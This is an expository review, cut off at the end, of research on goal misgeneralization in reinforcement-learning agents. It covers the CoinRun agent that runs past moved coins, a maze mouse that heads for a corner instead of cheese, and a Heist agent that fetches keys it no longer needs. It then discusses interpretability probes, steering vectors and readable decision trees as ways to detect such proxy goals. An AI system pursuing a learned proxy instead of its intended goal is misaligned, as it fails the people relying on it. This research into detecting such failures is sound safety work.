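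Even if a system were clearly classified as an agent, that wouldn't be evidence that it has a single objective. Orseau and colleagues point out that it is natural to describe the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo as an agent, although it only reacts to the board, because "it wants to win" is so much shorter than a list of its weights. A bundle of heuristics that reliably reaches a target would count as an agent for the same reason. The CoinRun policy might even be classified as a device. The table lists the triangle that turns at walls as a device, and "move right, and jump if something is in the way" is a very similar rule. If the calculation were feasible for CoinRun, the most famous case of goal misgeneralization could fail to meet the formal definition.

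In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) note that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small grids, and propose a measure that needs less computation. It scores a whole policy by how much more likely the policy is to arise from solving a randomly chosen reward function than from being picked at random. In artificial environments with ten states, the most useful clue was whether the policy keeps the agent in the same state. Like the earlier method, this score doesn't distinguish good heuristics from a single objective, because good heuristics also produce policies that earn a lot of some reward.

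*Discovering agents* discusses another definition, under which a system is an agent if it would adapt when its actions began to have different effects. A thermostat does not qualify, because it would keep switching on the heater even if the heater had started to cool the room. Most systems trained by reinforcement learning would change their policy only if someone retrained them, so under this definition the training process, rather than the trained system, counts as an agent.

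### What it took to find the failures

All of these tests needed changed conditions but not a deployment, so a developer could have run any of them on the day training finished, using little compute compared with training.

Knowing what to change was the harder part. *More examples of goal misgeneralization* says the Gopher test began with a suspicion that a model which has to gather information for a task might come to gather it for its own sake. The researchers turned this into the arithmetic exercise, and it worked immediately. Monster Gridworld took much more adjustment. The agent ran away from the monsters at first, so the researchers made the monsters faster to give it a reason to pick up shields. A systematic search for levels that reveal these failures would reduce the need for such guesses.

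Sometimes a broad test is enough to reveal the failure. Shah and colleagues also describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and learned to do so by following an expert partner. When they paired it with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed that one too, although it could observe its reward going down. Nobody had designed this agent to show goal misgeneralization, and the failure appeared when it was paired with partners it had not trained with.

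## Predicting when the maze agent goes for the cheese

Most of the tests on changed levels counted how often an agent failed. The maze agent from the 5×5 region can be studied in more detail because the same network fetches the cheese in some mazes and passes it by in others. Any feature of the maze that predicts this choice is a candidate trigger.

Mini and colleagues generated 10,000 mazes with the cheese placed anywhere and ran the mouse once in each. Often the cheese lay on the way to the top-right corner, so the mouse didn't have to choose between them. The researchers therefore kept only mazes with a decision square, where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner split. They also discarded mazes with the cheese inside the 5×5 region, where it had been in training. In the remaining 5,239 mazes, always guessing that the mouse would get the cheese would have been right 71.4% of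 the time.

To improve on this, the team used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. They started with 11 features, mostly distances between landmarks, and settled on three:

log-odds of getting the cheese = 1.355 − 1.405·C − 0.577·P − 0.516·S

C is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square, P is the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and S is the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. The team fitted the weights on 80% of the mazes and predicted the outcome in the other 20%, repeating this for ten random splits. On average, 82.4% of the predictions were right, with nearly two-fifths fewer errors than always guessing the same outcome. No method could reach 100%, because the mouse draws its moves at random from the policy's probabilities and may act differently on two runs through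 the same maze.

The weights only make sense if the team rescaled each distance to standard deviations from its average. If so, the mouse gets the cheese about 79% of the time when all three distances are average, 70% when only S is one standard deviation longer, and 49% when only C is one standard deviation longer. Mini and colleagues warn against relying on the sizes of the weights and trust their signs more.

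### Why straight lines matter

This accuracy alone doesn't show that the mouse pursues different goals in different contexts, though Mini and colleagues take it as evidence of this. A mouse with fixed values for the cheese and the corner would also be predictable, but only from the lengths of its paths to each. Straight-line distance wouldn't affect its choice. Being far away wouldn't hide the cheese either, because the whole maze is on the screen at every step.

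S nevertheless helped predict the outcome after the regression accounted for P. According to Mini and colleagues, Turner had proposed this test before the project began, reasoning that training had rewarded the mouse for going to nearby cheese, so the habit should be stronger when the cheese looks close. Turner could predict this from a description of the training, but the team needed new mazes to check it because the mouse always gets the cheese inside the 5×5 region.

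Differences in skill are unlikely to explain the effect. For a given number of steps, a shorter straight line to the cheese means a more winding path. If the mouse tended to get lost on winding paths, it would miss the cheese more often when the cheese was visually closer, but the regression shows the opposite. The discount is also so slight that a few extra squares should hardly matter, even to a mouse that measures the path correctly. The effect is therefore probably not due to a mouse with a single objective misjudging path lengths by using the straight line as a rough guide.

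The main problem with the result is its size:

| Distances in the regression | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always guess "cheese") | 71.4% |
| C, P and S | 82.4% |
| C and P | 81.7% |
| C and S | 81.9% |
| P and S | 75.9% |

Dropping S lowers accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, or about seven mazes in each test set of roughly 1,050. P and S are also correlated (r = 0.886), which multiplies the variance of each weight by about 4.6, using the standard formula 1/(1 − r²), and makes their separate effects hard to estimate. If the effect of path length is curved, S could pick up some of the curvature and appear to have its own effect. Mini and colleagues report in the comments on their earlier post that S was not predictive in some regressions on a second set of 10,000 mazes. The paper mentions only that its conclusions held on another set of that size.

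Editing a maze by hand gives better evidence because it can change one distance without changing the others. When Mini and colleagues lengthened only the path to the cheese, the mouse became far less likely to go for it. Edits that change only S are harder to make, and the team's attempts gave mixed results. The paper's main text says that visual proximity activates the pursuit of cheese, but its appendix says only that the team suspects an effect.

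The evidence for C is much firmer, and C is also a straight-line distance. Dropping it costs 6.5 points. Its effect also runs against what fixed values would suggest. When the cheese is close to the corner, the corner tends to be close to the decision square as well, and this should make the corner more tempting. In fact the mouse goes for the cheese more often. Mini and colleagues show one maze in which it goes four squares out of its way for cheese near the corner, and another in which it refuses a detour of two squares for cheese farther from the corner. Suppose the cheese is worth a, the corner is worth b, and the corner is m₁ steps from the decision square in the first maze and m₂ in the second. The two choices then require

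aγ⁴ > bγ^m₁ and aγ² < bγ^m₂

which is possible only if m₂ is smaller than m₁ − 2. The corner would have to be a shorter walk away in the maze where the cheese is farther from it. Shard theory has a simpler explanation, which is that the mouse only ever got cheese near the corner in training, so its cheese habit is strongest there.

### The factor that dropped out

The team's original regression had four factors and predicted 83.3% of outcomes in a sample where always guessing the same outcome scored 69.1%. The extra factor was the straight-line distance from the decision square to the top-right region. Its weight was positive, so the mouse was more likely to choose the cheese when the decision square was farther from the corner. This confused the researchers, who had expected the opposite because a decision far from the corner looks less like training.

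A commenter warned Mini and colleagues that when features are correlated, even the sign of a regression weight can be misleading. In a follow-up analysis, they took the six features that each predicted better than a constant guess, ran regressions on 2,000 random splits of the data and 200 random subsets of those features, and kept the three whose weights never changed sign. The distance from the decision square to the corner was not among the six, so they dropped it as a statistical artifact.

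That may have been too hasty. Another commenter on the original post pointed out that a mouse that avoids long walks should prefer the cheese when the corner is far away, which is what a positive weight means. The regression on all six features has a similar pattern. The mazes have no loops, so the path from the cheese to the corner always runs through the decision square, and its length is P plus the number of steps from that square to the corner. Mini and colleagues give this total length a weight of +1.142. With P held fixed, the total grows only when the corner is more steps from the decision square.

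The six features together predict 84.1% of outcomes, 1.7 points more than the three, which is a larger difference than dropping either P or S makes. The team treats a change of sign as a reason to distrust a feature, but a feature can change sign for a good reason. The distance to the corner is confounded with the cheese's distance from the corner, so its own effect appears only once the regression separates the two. The mouse may therefore compare the walk to the cheese with the walk to the corner after all. Even so, fixed values would not explain the results, because C keeps a large negative weight in the same regression.

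A more complicated single objective might still work. The team suggested one in which the mouse gains more each turn the closer it is to the corner, gains a fixed amount for the cheese, discounts the future and doesn't know that the cheese ends the episode. The mouse would then lose little by making a detour near the corner, because it would still collect nearly the full amount each turn. Such a mouse would respond to P and C but have no reason to respond to S. An effect of S would therefore be the strongest evidence against this objective, but S is also the least certain of the three distances. The researchers doubted that the objective would fit the data in detail, but left the check for later.

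### Other networks and larger regions

Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 of these networks, with the cheese in a top-right region that ranged from 1×1 to 15×15 squares. The mice trained with the two smallest regions did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5×5 squares. Mini and colleagues ran the regression with C, P and S on the other 13, using about 550 mazes for each. The weights of C and P were negative in all 13. The weight of S was clearly negative in seven, within 0.05 of zero in five and positive in one, and it was strongest in the 5×5 network that the team had chosen to study. With a tenth as many mazes, a small effect could easily disappear, especially since this kind of regression pushes weak weights to exactly zero. Even so, the influence of visual closeness to the mouse could be peculiar to some networks, whereas closeness to the corner matters in all 13.

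Langosco and colleagues found that the mouse did better on mazes with the cheese anywhere as its training region grew, but kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. In the regressions, C still has a strong negative weight for the 15×15 network, even though the cheese could be almost anywhere in some of that network's training mazes, since the largest mazes are 25×25 and many are smaller. Abdel Sadek and colleagues saw a similar failure in their own maze with cheese in the corner, and confirmed that their agents could still pursue the proxy.

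Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, studied a simple environment in which the experimenter could specify some goals to the agent explicitly but not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of possible goals. Dorn and colleagues suggest that subtle features of the environment act as a substitute for the missing instruction and determine which goal the agent pursues. This is very close to the idea of a context-triggered heuristic. But they also found the choice of goal often inexplicable, and we can't use a trigger to predict behavior if no one can identify it. Brown and Young have since tried to predict such preferences from what agents pursued in training.

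### Did the mouse learn a goal that fits its training?

Turner used the 5×5 mouse to argue against a common explanation of goal misgeneralization. According to this explanation, training selects for policies that earn the most reward. If pursuing any of several goals would earn the same amount, the network's inductive biases, its built-in leanings towards some solutions over others, determine which goal it learns. This explanation fits the mouse that always found its cheese in the corner square, since going to the cheese and going to the corner earned it the same reward.

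The 5×5 case has no such tie, because going to the corner region isn't enough to earn full reward. Turner argues in the comments on the original post that if reward took strict priority over inductive biases, training should have produced a mouse that always goes to the cheese. Instead, the network learned several goals that are active in different situations, and some of them wouldn't maximize reward on their own.

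Turner's argument doesn't show that training failed to select for reward, because "head for the corner, then take any nearby cheese" is a single policy that fits training perfectly. The mouse always gets the cheese when it is inside the region, so its policy earns as much reward in training as pure cheese-seeking, and inductive biases could have decided between the two. The argument does show that a policy can earn full reward without having any one simple target that would earn full reward by itself.

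The reply is less convincing for new mazes, where it needs a definition of "nearby". If "nearby" meant within a fixed distance of the mouse, the distance from the cheese to the corner shouldn't also matter, but it is the best predictor. None of the 5,239 mazes had cheese in the corner region, so if the mouse had started looking only after it got there, it would rarely have found any. It got the cheese in 71.4% of them. A definition that fits these results has to vary with the cheese's position in the maze, which makes the single policy hard to distinguish from a set of habits with triggers.

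One reader asked whether anyone holds the view that Turner attacks. If inductive biases only broke ties, a network that memorized its training data would almost always win, and the reader had never seen anyone predict that. This is a fair objection to the strict version, and Turner claimed to have refuted only the "extremely confident" versions. But a milder version does seem to exist. Langosco and colleagues were somewhat surprised that the mouse kept heading for the corner after the corner had become an imperfect proxy. That is surprising only if one expects training to remove habits that don't earn full reward by themselves. Their own account of the causes doesn't depend on this expectation, since it requires only that the proxy correlate with the intended goal in training. In the 5×5 mazes, the corner habit brings the mouse to the right area and the cheese habit takes it from there to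 the cheese, so there is little pressure in training to remove either.

### Would a model-based agent do better?

Another commenter doubted that people could learn much about stronger agents from such a weak one, and proposed repeating the experiment with DreamerV3. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) presents this algorithm, which handles more than 150 tasks with the same settings and was the first to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch. DreamerV3 learns a world model that predicts the results of each action, and trains its actor and critic on futures the model generates.

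The commenter gave a 50% chance that DreamerV3, trained on the same 5×5 mazes, would get the cheese more than 90% of the time in new mazes, and a 20% chance that it would do so more than 99% of the time. Turner would have been somewhat surprised by a success rate above 90% and very surprised by one above 99%. Turner added that an agent that used its world model to plan while acting would be a substantially different case. When DreamerV3 acts, its actor responds directly to the world model's current state, without tree search.

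No one appears to have published results from such an experiment. Turner's position has some support, because the generated futures start from situations the agent met in training, which gives the actor no practice at fetching cheese from the far side of the maze. The nearest recent evidence comes from *AnyGoal* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether world models still predict well when behaviour serves a new goal. The models had difficulty even when training had covered the relevant states and actions separately and only the combinations were new. The benchmark measures prediction rather than which goal an agent pursues, but a world model that predicts poorly off the usual routes would be of limited help to a mouse that has to leave them.

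Turner's argument from the update rule covers only model-free training, so a high score for DreamerV3 would not refute it, but would make the maze results a poor guide to agents that learn a world model. The commenter also expected that small changes to the training levels, such as adding a second cheese region in the bottom-right corner, would be enough to produce a mouse that always finds the cheese. Turner disagreed about many such changes, pointing out that even the 15×15 mouse sometimes went to the top-right corner. But Turner thought that one of the commenter's suggestions, keeping 25 possible cheese squares but scattering them across the whole maze, had a good chance of producing something closer to a general cheese-seeker.

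## What inspection of the networks showed

The maze evidence so far comes from watching where the mouse went. Researchers can also look inside these networks by recording and changing any number a network computes. If an agent has one learned objective, some part of the network should play that role in every level, whereas context-triggered heuristics should appear as separate mechanisms that the situation switches on and off. Inspection might also reveal a failure earlier, since anyone can examine a network while it plays ordinary training levels.

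### The coin and the end wall

In 2020, Jacob Hilton and colleagues examined a CoinRun agent in *Understanding RL Vision*. They combined attribution, which estimates how much each part of the picture contributes to one of the network's outputs, with a technique that sorts the activations into a few features. Some features corresponded to recognizable objects, such as coins and buzzsaws. On ordinary levels, the coin appeared to raise the critic's estimate of future reward.

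A developer who saw this would probably have concluded that the agent was pursuing the coin. Yet when the CoinRun team ran the same published network on levels with a moved coin, it ran past the coin to the end, just as their own agent did. Attribution on training levels was available before anyone moved a coin, but it was falsely reassuring. It may still have been accurate, because a visible coin on those levels always means that reward is near and a good critic should respond to it. The critic's response is little evidence of what the actor will do.

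The team then applied the same tools to levels with moved coins, where the critic's estimate generally no longer depended on the coin. A single feature had detected coins on ordinary levels, but several features responded to them on the changed levels, and some of these also responded to buzzsaws or coloured ground. The team found this inconclusive, although it suggested that how the network detects coins depends on their surroundings.

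Hilton questioned the team's use of the changed levels both to choose which features to study and to measure how those features affected the critic. The technique keeps only the most important features, so it could have left out a coin feature that was still in the network but had a weaker effect. Hilton asked what would happen if the team chose the features on ordinary levels and measured their effect on the changed ones.

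Hilton also pointed out that a weaker effect could have two causes. The early layers might respond less to a coin in an unusual place, which would mean the agent has trouble recognizing it. Or the later layers might give the same response less weight, which would mean the agent recognizes the coin but attaches less importance to it. Hilton expected a mixture of both. Hilton's team had trained the network on an older version of CoinRun that draws grey squares in the top-left of the picture. The changed levels lacked these squares, so they differed from the training levels in more than the coin's position.

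Koch and colleagues later made a simpler comparison that didn't require choosing features. They took 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin, and recorded the critic's estimate for each. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, but the coin made no significant difference at any stage. They also calculated how strongly the estimate would respond to a small change in each pixel. The resulting maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin.

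Such a map needs only an ordinary frame, so a developer could have made one before any shift. If it had highlighted the end wall, that would have been a weak reason to try moving the coin, because a map of the effects of small pixel changes doesn't show what happens when a whole object disappears. Comparing images with and without the coin is more informative, but it requires images of the end of a level with no coin, which never occur in training. By the strict standard these images count as new levels, though they are very easy to make.

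### An actor and a critic that disagree

Koch and colleagues made the end wall permeable to find out whether the actor shared the critic's preference for the wall. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent stood just in front of the wall, where the coin had always been in training. If the actor had the same target, it should have stopped there or come back after passing through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time. With this many trials, the true stopping rate is unlikely to be above about 2.6%.

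Koch and colleagues concluded that the critic had learned "move to the wall" and the actor "move right", even though the two outputs share image-processing layers and learned from the same reward. The difference appeared as soon as the level changed. This fits poorly with the idea that training gives a network one objective.

The disagreement is possible because the actor never consults the critic when it chooses an action. The critic affects the actor only during training, through the advantage. For a single step it is

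A = r + γV(next) − V(now)

where r is the reward for the step and V is the critic's estimate. On training levels, a step to the right usually led to a frame with a higher V, until the coin ended the episode. The critic therefore kept rewarding a direction. The actor never had to learn where to stop, because no training frame showed the far side of the wall.

Suppose V falls from 9 to 7 (invented numbers) as the agent passes through the wall. The step earns no reward, so the advantage is 0.999 × 7 − 9, or about −2. If training continued on these levels, the first updates would tend to teach the actor to stay at the wall, although there is nothing there to collect.

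A defender of the single objective can answer that the critic isn't part of the finished agent. Deleting it after training would not change any action, and it forecasts reward, which the agent need not pursue. That leaves only the actor, which did the same thing all 114 times. This is a good answer, and the result fits a single objective of moving right as well as it fits a habit that is always active. The result does rule out "move to the wall" and "move to the coin's old location". It also means a developer can't learn the actor's target by reading the critic, even though the critic is much easier to read.

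### Channels that follow the cheese

The maze network passes its picture through 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position. About halfway through, it has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of activations, for a total of 32,768. Each grid roughly preserves the layout of the maze. Mini and colleagues looked through these channels with the cheese in different places and found 11 in which a patch of positive activations moved with the cheese.

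The researchers tested what these 11 channels do by replacing their activations with those from another maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing, while activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should make the mouse act as if the cheese had moved. Over 200 mazes, the replacement changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese positions differed and 11% when they matched. The 11% would be close to zero if the channels carried only the cheese's position, so they must also carry some other information.

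Mini and colleagues got a weaker result when they averaged the change in action probabilities over all the open squares in 30 mazes. Replacing the cheese channels' values with values from random mazes changed the probabilities by 1.26% on average, compared with 0.88% when the values came from mazes with the cheese in the same place. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. Replacing the cheese channels therefore changed the mouse's action probabilities more than replacing random ones, even when the cheese hadn't moved. The team suspected that they had picked channels with an unusually large influence. Averaging over the whole maze also hides large changes at a few important squares, and one reader suggested weighting each square by how often the mouse visits it.

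In a more striking test, researchers set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5, as if there were cheese at the corresponding place. The mouse often went there and ignored the real cheese. To measure this, Mini and colleagues computed the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves along the direct path to each target square. In 13×13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These are probabilities per move, so a mouse would make 20 correct moves in a row about once in 6,000 attempts at 0.647 and about once in 1,400 at 0.695, although it can also arrive after a few wrong moves. One of the researchers guessed that editing 11 activations would get the mouse to the top-left of a large maze about half the time and to the bottom-right about 14% of the time.

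Moving the real cheese worked better than any of these edits, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the edits didn't change. The edits also worked less well the farther the target was from the mouse's path to the top-right corner. When the team copied in activations from a maze with cheese in the bottom-right, the mouse usually went to the top-right corner anyway. The mouse also tends to ignore real cheese far from that corner, and the same mechanism makes it ignore a false signal of cheese there.

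A developer could have found these channels using only training mazes, because the cheese moved within the 5×5 region and the positive patch would have moved with it. The developer could then have set an activation far from the corner in an ordinary training maze and seen whether the mouse went there. This would have imitated misplaced cheese without a new maze, and a weak response would have been a warning. But the later layers never received such a signal in training, so the mouse might have responded differently to real cheese. Mini and colleagues had no reason to limit themselves to training mazes, and moved the cheese freely.

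### Subtracting the cheese

The same team found a way to make the mouse ignore cheese without identifying any channels. For example, a network might have only two activations. With the mouse on its starting square, they are (5, 2) when the maze contains cheese and (1, 2) when someone has erased it. The difference, (4, 0), is the "cheese vector". Later, when the mouse is elsewhere in the maze, the activations are (6, 3). Subtracting the cheese vector gives (2, 3), and the network computes its action from these numbers instead.

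In the real network the vector has 32,768 entries. The researchers calculated it once, with the mouse at the starting square, and subtracted it wherever the mouse went. Calculating a new vector at every square would only have restored the activations of a maze without cheese. Across 100 mazes, subtracting the vector made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square. Adding random numbers of a similar size made its movements incoherent, so the effect wasn't just the result of damaging the network.

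Turner then tried the method on the other networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained, after predicting with 80% confidence that it would work on at least seven of the 14. It worked on every network that went out of its way for cheese, though the result was ambiguous for the one trained on a 2×2 region. It had no effect on the mouse trained with cheese always in the corner square, because cheese played no part in that mouse's decisions. "Go to the corner" therefore describes both that mouse's behavior and its decision-making well, but it doesn't describe the other mice, because cheese has its own influence on their decisions.

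Turner also made a "top-right vector" by subtracting the activations in the original maze from those in the same maze with an added corridor to the extreme top-right. Adding this vector drew the mouse to the corner, even in mazes where it would otherwise have stopped short. Adding it while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects.

This shows that the mouse's attraction to the corner and its attraction to the cheese are at least partly separate. It doesn't rule out a single objective in which the cheese is worth a and the corner is worth b, because a and b could be adjusted separately. But if the vectors adjusted a and b, adding and subtracting each vector should have opposite effects. Adding the cheese vector didn't make the mouse seek cheese more, and subtracting the top-right vector didn't make it avoid the corner. Turner could not explain either result.

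### Knowing where the cheese is

One reader of the original post asked why channel 55 should count as part of the mouse's motivation, when it might only encode the mouse's belief about where the cheese is. This would explain why adding the cheese vector has no effect, since a mouse that already sees the cheese learns nothing from a second signal in the same place. It would also explain why a cheese vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of its original position. In many mazes, though not in a few others, subtracting the vector had exactly the same effect as hiding the cheese.

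Another reader compared the subtraction to painting the cheese out of the picture. If so, the subtraction should work at any layer where the network is still identifying what the picture contains, and stop working at the layer where the network starts selecting moves.

The team replied first that the channels seem to feed different computations. Editing channel 88 has nearly the same effect as editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 affects the mouse only in certain parts of the maze. Each channel could therefore feed a slightly different cheese-seeking habit, with its own conditions. Turner also replied that "motivation" is shorthand for everything in the network that draws the mouse towards the cheese's location, and that any motivation will look mechanical when someone examines its parts. The reader doubted that editing beliefs would give reliable control over an agent clever enough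 to make complicated plans, and Turner agreed.

Turner's use of the word is reasonable, but on that definition the 11 channels aren't evidence for one description over the other, because a mouse with a single objective that included cheese would also need to represent where the cheese was. Mini and colleagues call the channels "goal representations", but "target locations" would be a safer name. The two descriptions differ on what makes the mouse go to the cheese in one maze and not in another. Channel 42 provides some evidence on this, but the team judged it by eye from a small number of mazes.

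### A channel that signals "up"

Another researcher examined the same network closer to its output. They built two mazes that differed by a single wall, so that the path to the cheese led up in one and right in the other, and searched for activations that differed between the two. The search identified channel 121 in the last convolutional layer. When the sum of its activations was high, the path to the cheese usually led up.

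When the sum was above 30, the cheese was almost certainly up in mazes with cheese in the 5×5 training region, but a high sum was a much weaker sign of this in mazes with cheese elsewhere. The researcher then took 1,000 mazes of each kind in which the sum was high and the mouse stood on the decision square. In the training-type mazes, the mouse went up, and the cheese was nearly always in that direction. In the others, the mouse still went up 95% of the time, but this usually took it away from the cheese. Some of this difference may arise because the decision squares were closer to both the cheese and the corner in the training-type mazes. Channel 73 showed almost the same pattern, with "right" in place of "up".

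Any network that chooses between directions must compute an "up" signal, so finding one this close to the output isn't surprising. The more interesting result is that the mouse found the cheese more often after the researcher edited channel 121. In 1,000 smaller mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, its success rate rose from 40% to 52%. The sampling error of this difference is only about two percentage points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. Other parts of the network evidently still carried enough information to guide the mouse to the cheese once channel 121 interfered less.

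The position of the cheese makes this result less impressive. The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner, so weakening a push upwards will tend to send it towards the bottom-right whether or not it is looking for cheese. Testing the same edit with cheese in the top-left corner would show whether it helps the mouse find cheese or only stops the mouse from going up.

The researcher proposed that many components each push for a particular move, some towards the cheese and some towards the corner, and that the larger total determines the move. One reader said this matched shard theory, and the researcher, who had not thought of the theory while writing, agreed. The proposal is still a hypothesis about the whole network based on a few channels. When the researcher set 16 of the most important channels to zero in one of the original mazes, the mouse's behaviour changed a great deal, but it would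 still have gone to the cheese.

Inspecting the network only in training mazes would have been misleading. Even at decision squares, a strong signal in channel 121 almost always pointed to the cheese, so a developer would have had good reason to label the channel "the cheese is up".

### An agent with four targets

In Heist, the game that Koch and colleagues adapted for Keys and Chests, the agent must collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order, opening a lock with each, before it can reach a gem. One researcher trained a smaller network with five convolutional layers on this game, then tested it in a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm. The agent could have walked straight to the gem, but it took the blue key first 93% of the time.

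The agent seems to keep a single fixed ranking of targets after the reason for it has gone, though the way the network produces that ranking is less like a fixed list. The researcher found that the same channels responded to all four objects, at different strengths, whereas the earlier cheese channels might have suggested a separate channel for each. Strongly negative activations marked the parts of the maze where the agent still had something to do, and they rose towards zero as it collected each object. In one channel, the average went from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 near the end.

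This suggests that the general level of activation tracks how far the game has progressed, and that the agent's next target depends on this level. The researcher tested the idea by adding the same number to every activation in a layer. With +4.8, the agent went for the green key first in 94% of trials. With −5.8, it went for the red key in 52%. It could still navigate in both cases. The switch to green makes sense because raising the activations makes them resemble a later stage of the game, when the agent has already collected the blue key. The switch to red has no such explanation. The researcher also found the useful values by trying many.

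Setting activations to zero gave better evidence, because zero is within their normal range. When the researcher did this in three arms of the maze, the agent always went to the fourth. It avoided the edited arms even after he or she shuffled the objects between them, so the signal marks places rather than particular objects. A target that depends on an internal sign of progress fits the heuristics description, and the trigger is at least partly known. But the ordinary behaviour also fits a single ranking. Choosing between the two descriptions requires deciding whether "blue first" is an objective or the result of a stage signal, and it may be both.

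The researcher also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict something from a network's activations. Probes on the third convolutional layer identified the agent's current target with 99.3% accuracy. Probes for the direction of its next move were less accurate, peaking at 67.3% in a later layer. The network seems to compute a target first and then a direction, which is more organized than reacting directly to what is on the screen.

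A developer could have seen the activations rise during ordinary training episodes. But the agent always needed the keys in training, so the activations could not have shown whether it would ignore keys it had no use for. The developer would have had to test the agent on a level without locks to find out that it still pursued the blue key.

### Policies that people can read

All these methods are attempts to interpret a network that nobody designed to be readable. An alternative is to train a readable policy, such as a decision tree, which chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no tests on the observation. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) introduced SYMPOL, which trains such a tree directly by reinforcement learning, with an ordinary neural network as the critic.

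SYMPOL's test for goal misgeneralization used DistShift, a small grid world in which the agent must get past lava to reach a goal. In training, the goal was always in the top-right corner and the lava never moved. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) reports that the agent solved the level consistently, but its tree showed that it had learned only to keep an empty square on its left, which amounts to following the wall, and not to step into lava. It had no rule for getting around lava, so it had not learned the task.

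Anyone reading the tree could predict the failure without building a new level. When the goal and the lava were in random places, the agent got stuck, as expected. Neural-network agents failed in the same way, but their weights did not make this obvious beforehand. After retraining on random layouts, the tree-based agent solved them, and its new tree contained rules for recognizing the goal and walking into it.

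Of the methods here, this is the clearest case in which inspection before the shift was enough. It is also an easy case, because the agent trained on one fixed layout and DistShift's designers built it to expose this kind of mistake. Under Koch and colleagues' distinction, an agent that gets stuck has a failure of capability, so DistShift may not be an example of goal misgeneralization. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, can still dodge and jump on new levels.

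Every decision tree is made of rules with visible triggers, so finding them in this one is not strong evidence for context-triggered heuristics. The retrained agent's policy is also a list of triggers and actions, even though that agent goes to the goal wherever it is. We therefore can't tell from the policy's form which description is better, although the form does let us check the rules.

Extending the method to CoinRun would be difficult because the game's observations are images, which Marton lists among the kinds of data that these trees don't yet handle well. Even with simple numerical observations, a tree can perform much worse than a neural network. In LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the tree averaged a reward of −57, compared with 241 for the network.

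Another option is to train a neural network first and then fit a tree that imitates it. In Marton's tests, these trees did much worse than the networks they copied, by roughly 2.5 to 3.4 standard deviations. A developer who reads such a tree is reading a different policy from the one that learned the task, and the two could differ in the rules that matter. SYMPOL avoids this problem because it trains the tree directly as the policy.

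### Planning in Sokoban

Model-free training can produce more than the habits seen in the maze and DistShift agents. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8×8 grid. The agent can't pull a box back, so one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Unlike the CoinRun agent, which was also trained model-free, this agent has memory and runs its network three times before each move.

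Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their results, and lets them influence what it does. They trained probes on the activations at each square to predict the direction from which the agent would next enter that square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. The probes did far better than similar probes given only the picture of the board. Together, their predictions usually formed connected routes from the boxes to the targets.

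The network extended these routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps before its first move, the predicted routes became more accurate during the wait. The board stayed the same during that time, so a network that only reacted to it would not be expected to improve.

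To check that the agent used these plans, they designed levels with a short route and a long one, and edited the activations so that the network would represent the long route as its plan. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The control used random directions of similar size in place of those the probes had learned:

| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
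| Agent's route, learned directions | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random directions | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, learned directions | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random directions | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The results for random directions varied widely between runs, but the learned directions did better in every layer. The plans also appeared in training around the time the agent began to benefit from extra time to think.

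This counts against treating every agent trained in this way as a collection of reflexes. It doesn't show that such agents have a single objective, because an agent could plan well to reach a target while its choice of target depended on context. It also doesn't show that the maze mouse plans. A careless move in Sokoban can make the puzzle unsolvable, while the mouse can always turn around. The mouse's network also has no memory and processes each picture only once, although Bush and colleagues report some evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent with a more conventional network.

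Bush and colleagues found the plans without using a distribution shift. They trained their probes on ordinary training levels, tested them on new levels of the same kind, and needed special levels only to confirm that the plans affected behaviour. The same probes would be less useful for predicting goal misgeneralization. In CoinRun, a plan to reach the coin and a plan to reach the end wall would follow the same route on every training level, so even a probe that decoded the route perfectly would not reveal which of the two the agent was heading for.

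## Training many agents and comparing them

Nearly everything researchers have learned by studying the internals of these networks comes from one or two trained copies of each. Another training run might have produced an agent that behaves differently. To find out, researchers have to train many agents, give them all the same tests and measure how much the results differ.

One such study grew out of a second maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, in which the agent looked for a yellow diagonal line instead of cheese. The line could be anywhere in the maze, so neither a corner nor a direction could serve as a proxy for it. They then put the agent in mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding mazes where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem). They said the agent had generalized by colour rather than shape, and that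 this was goal misgeneralization if the designer had wanted lines.

### Colour, shape or colour channel

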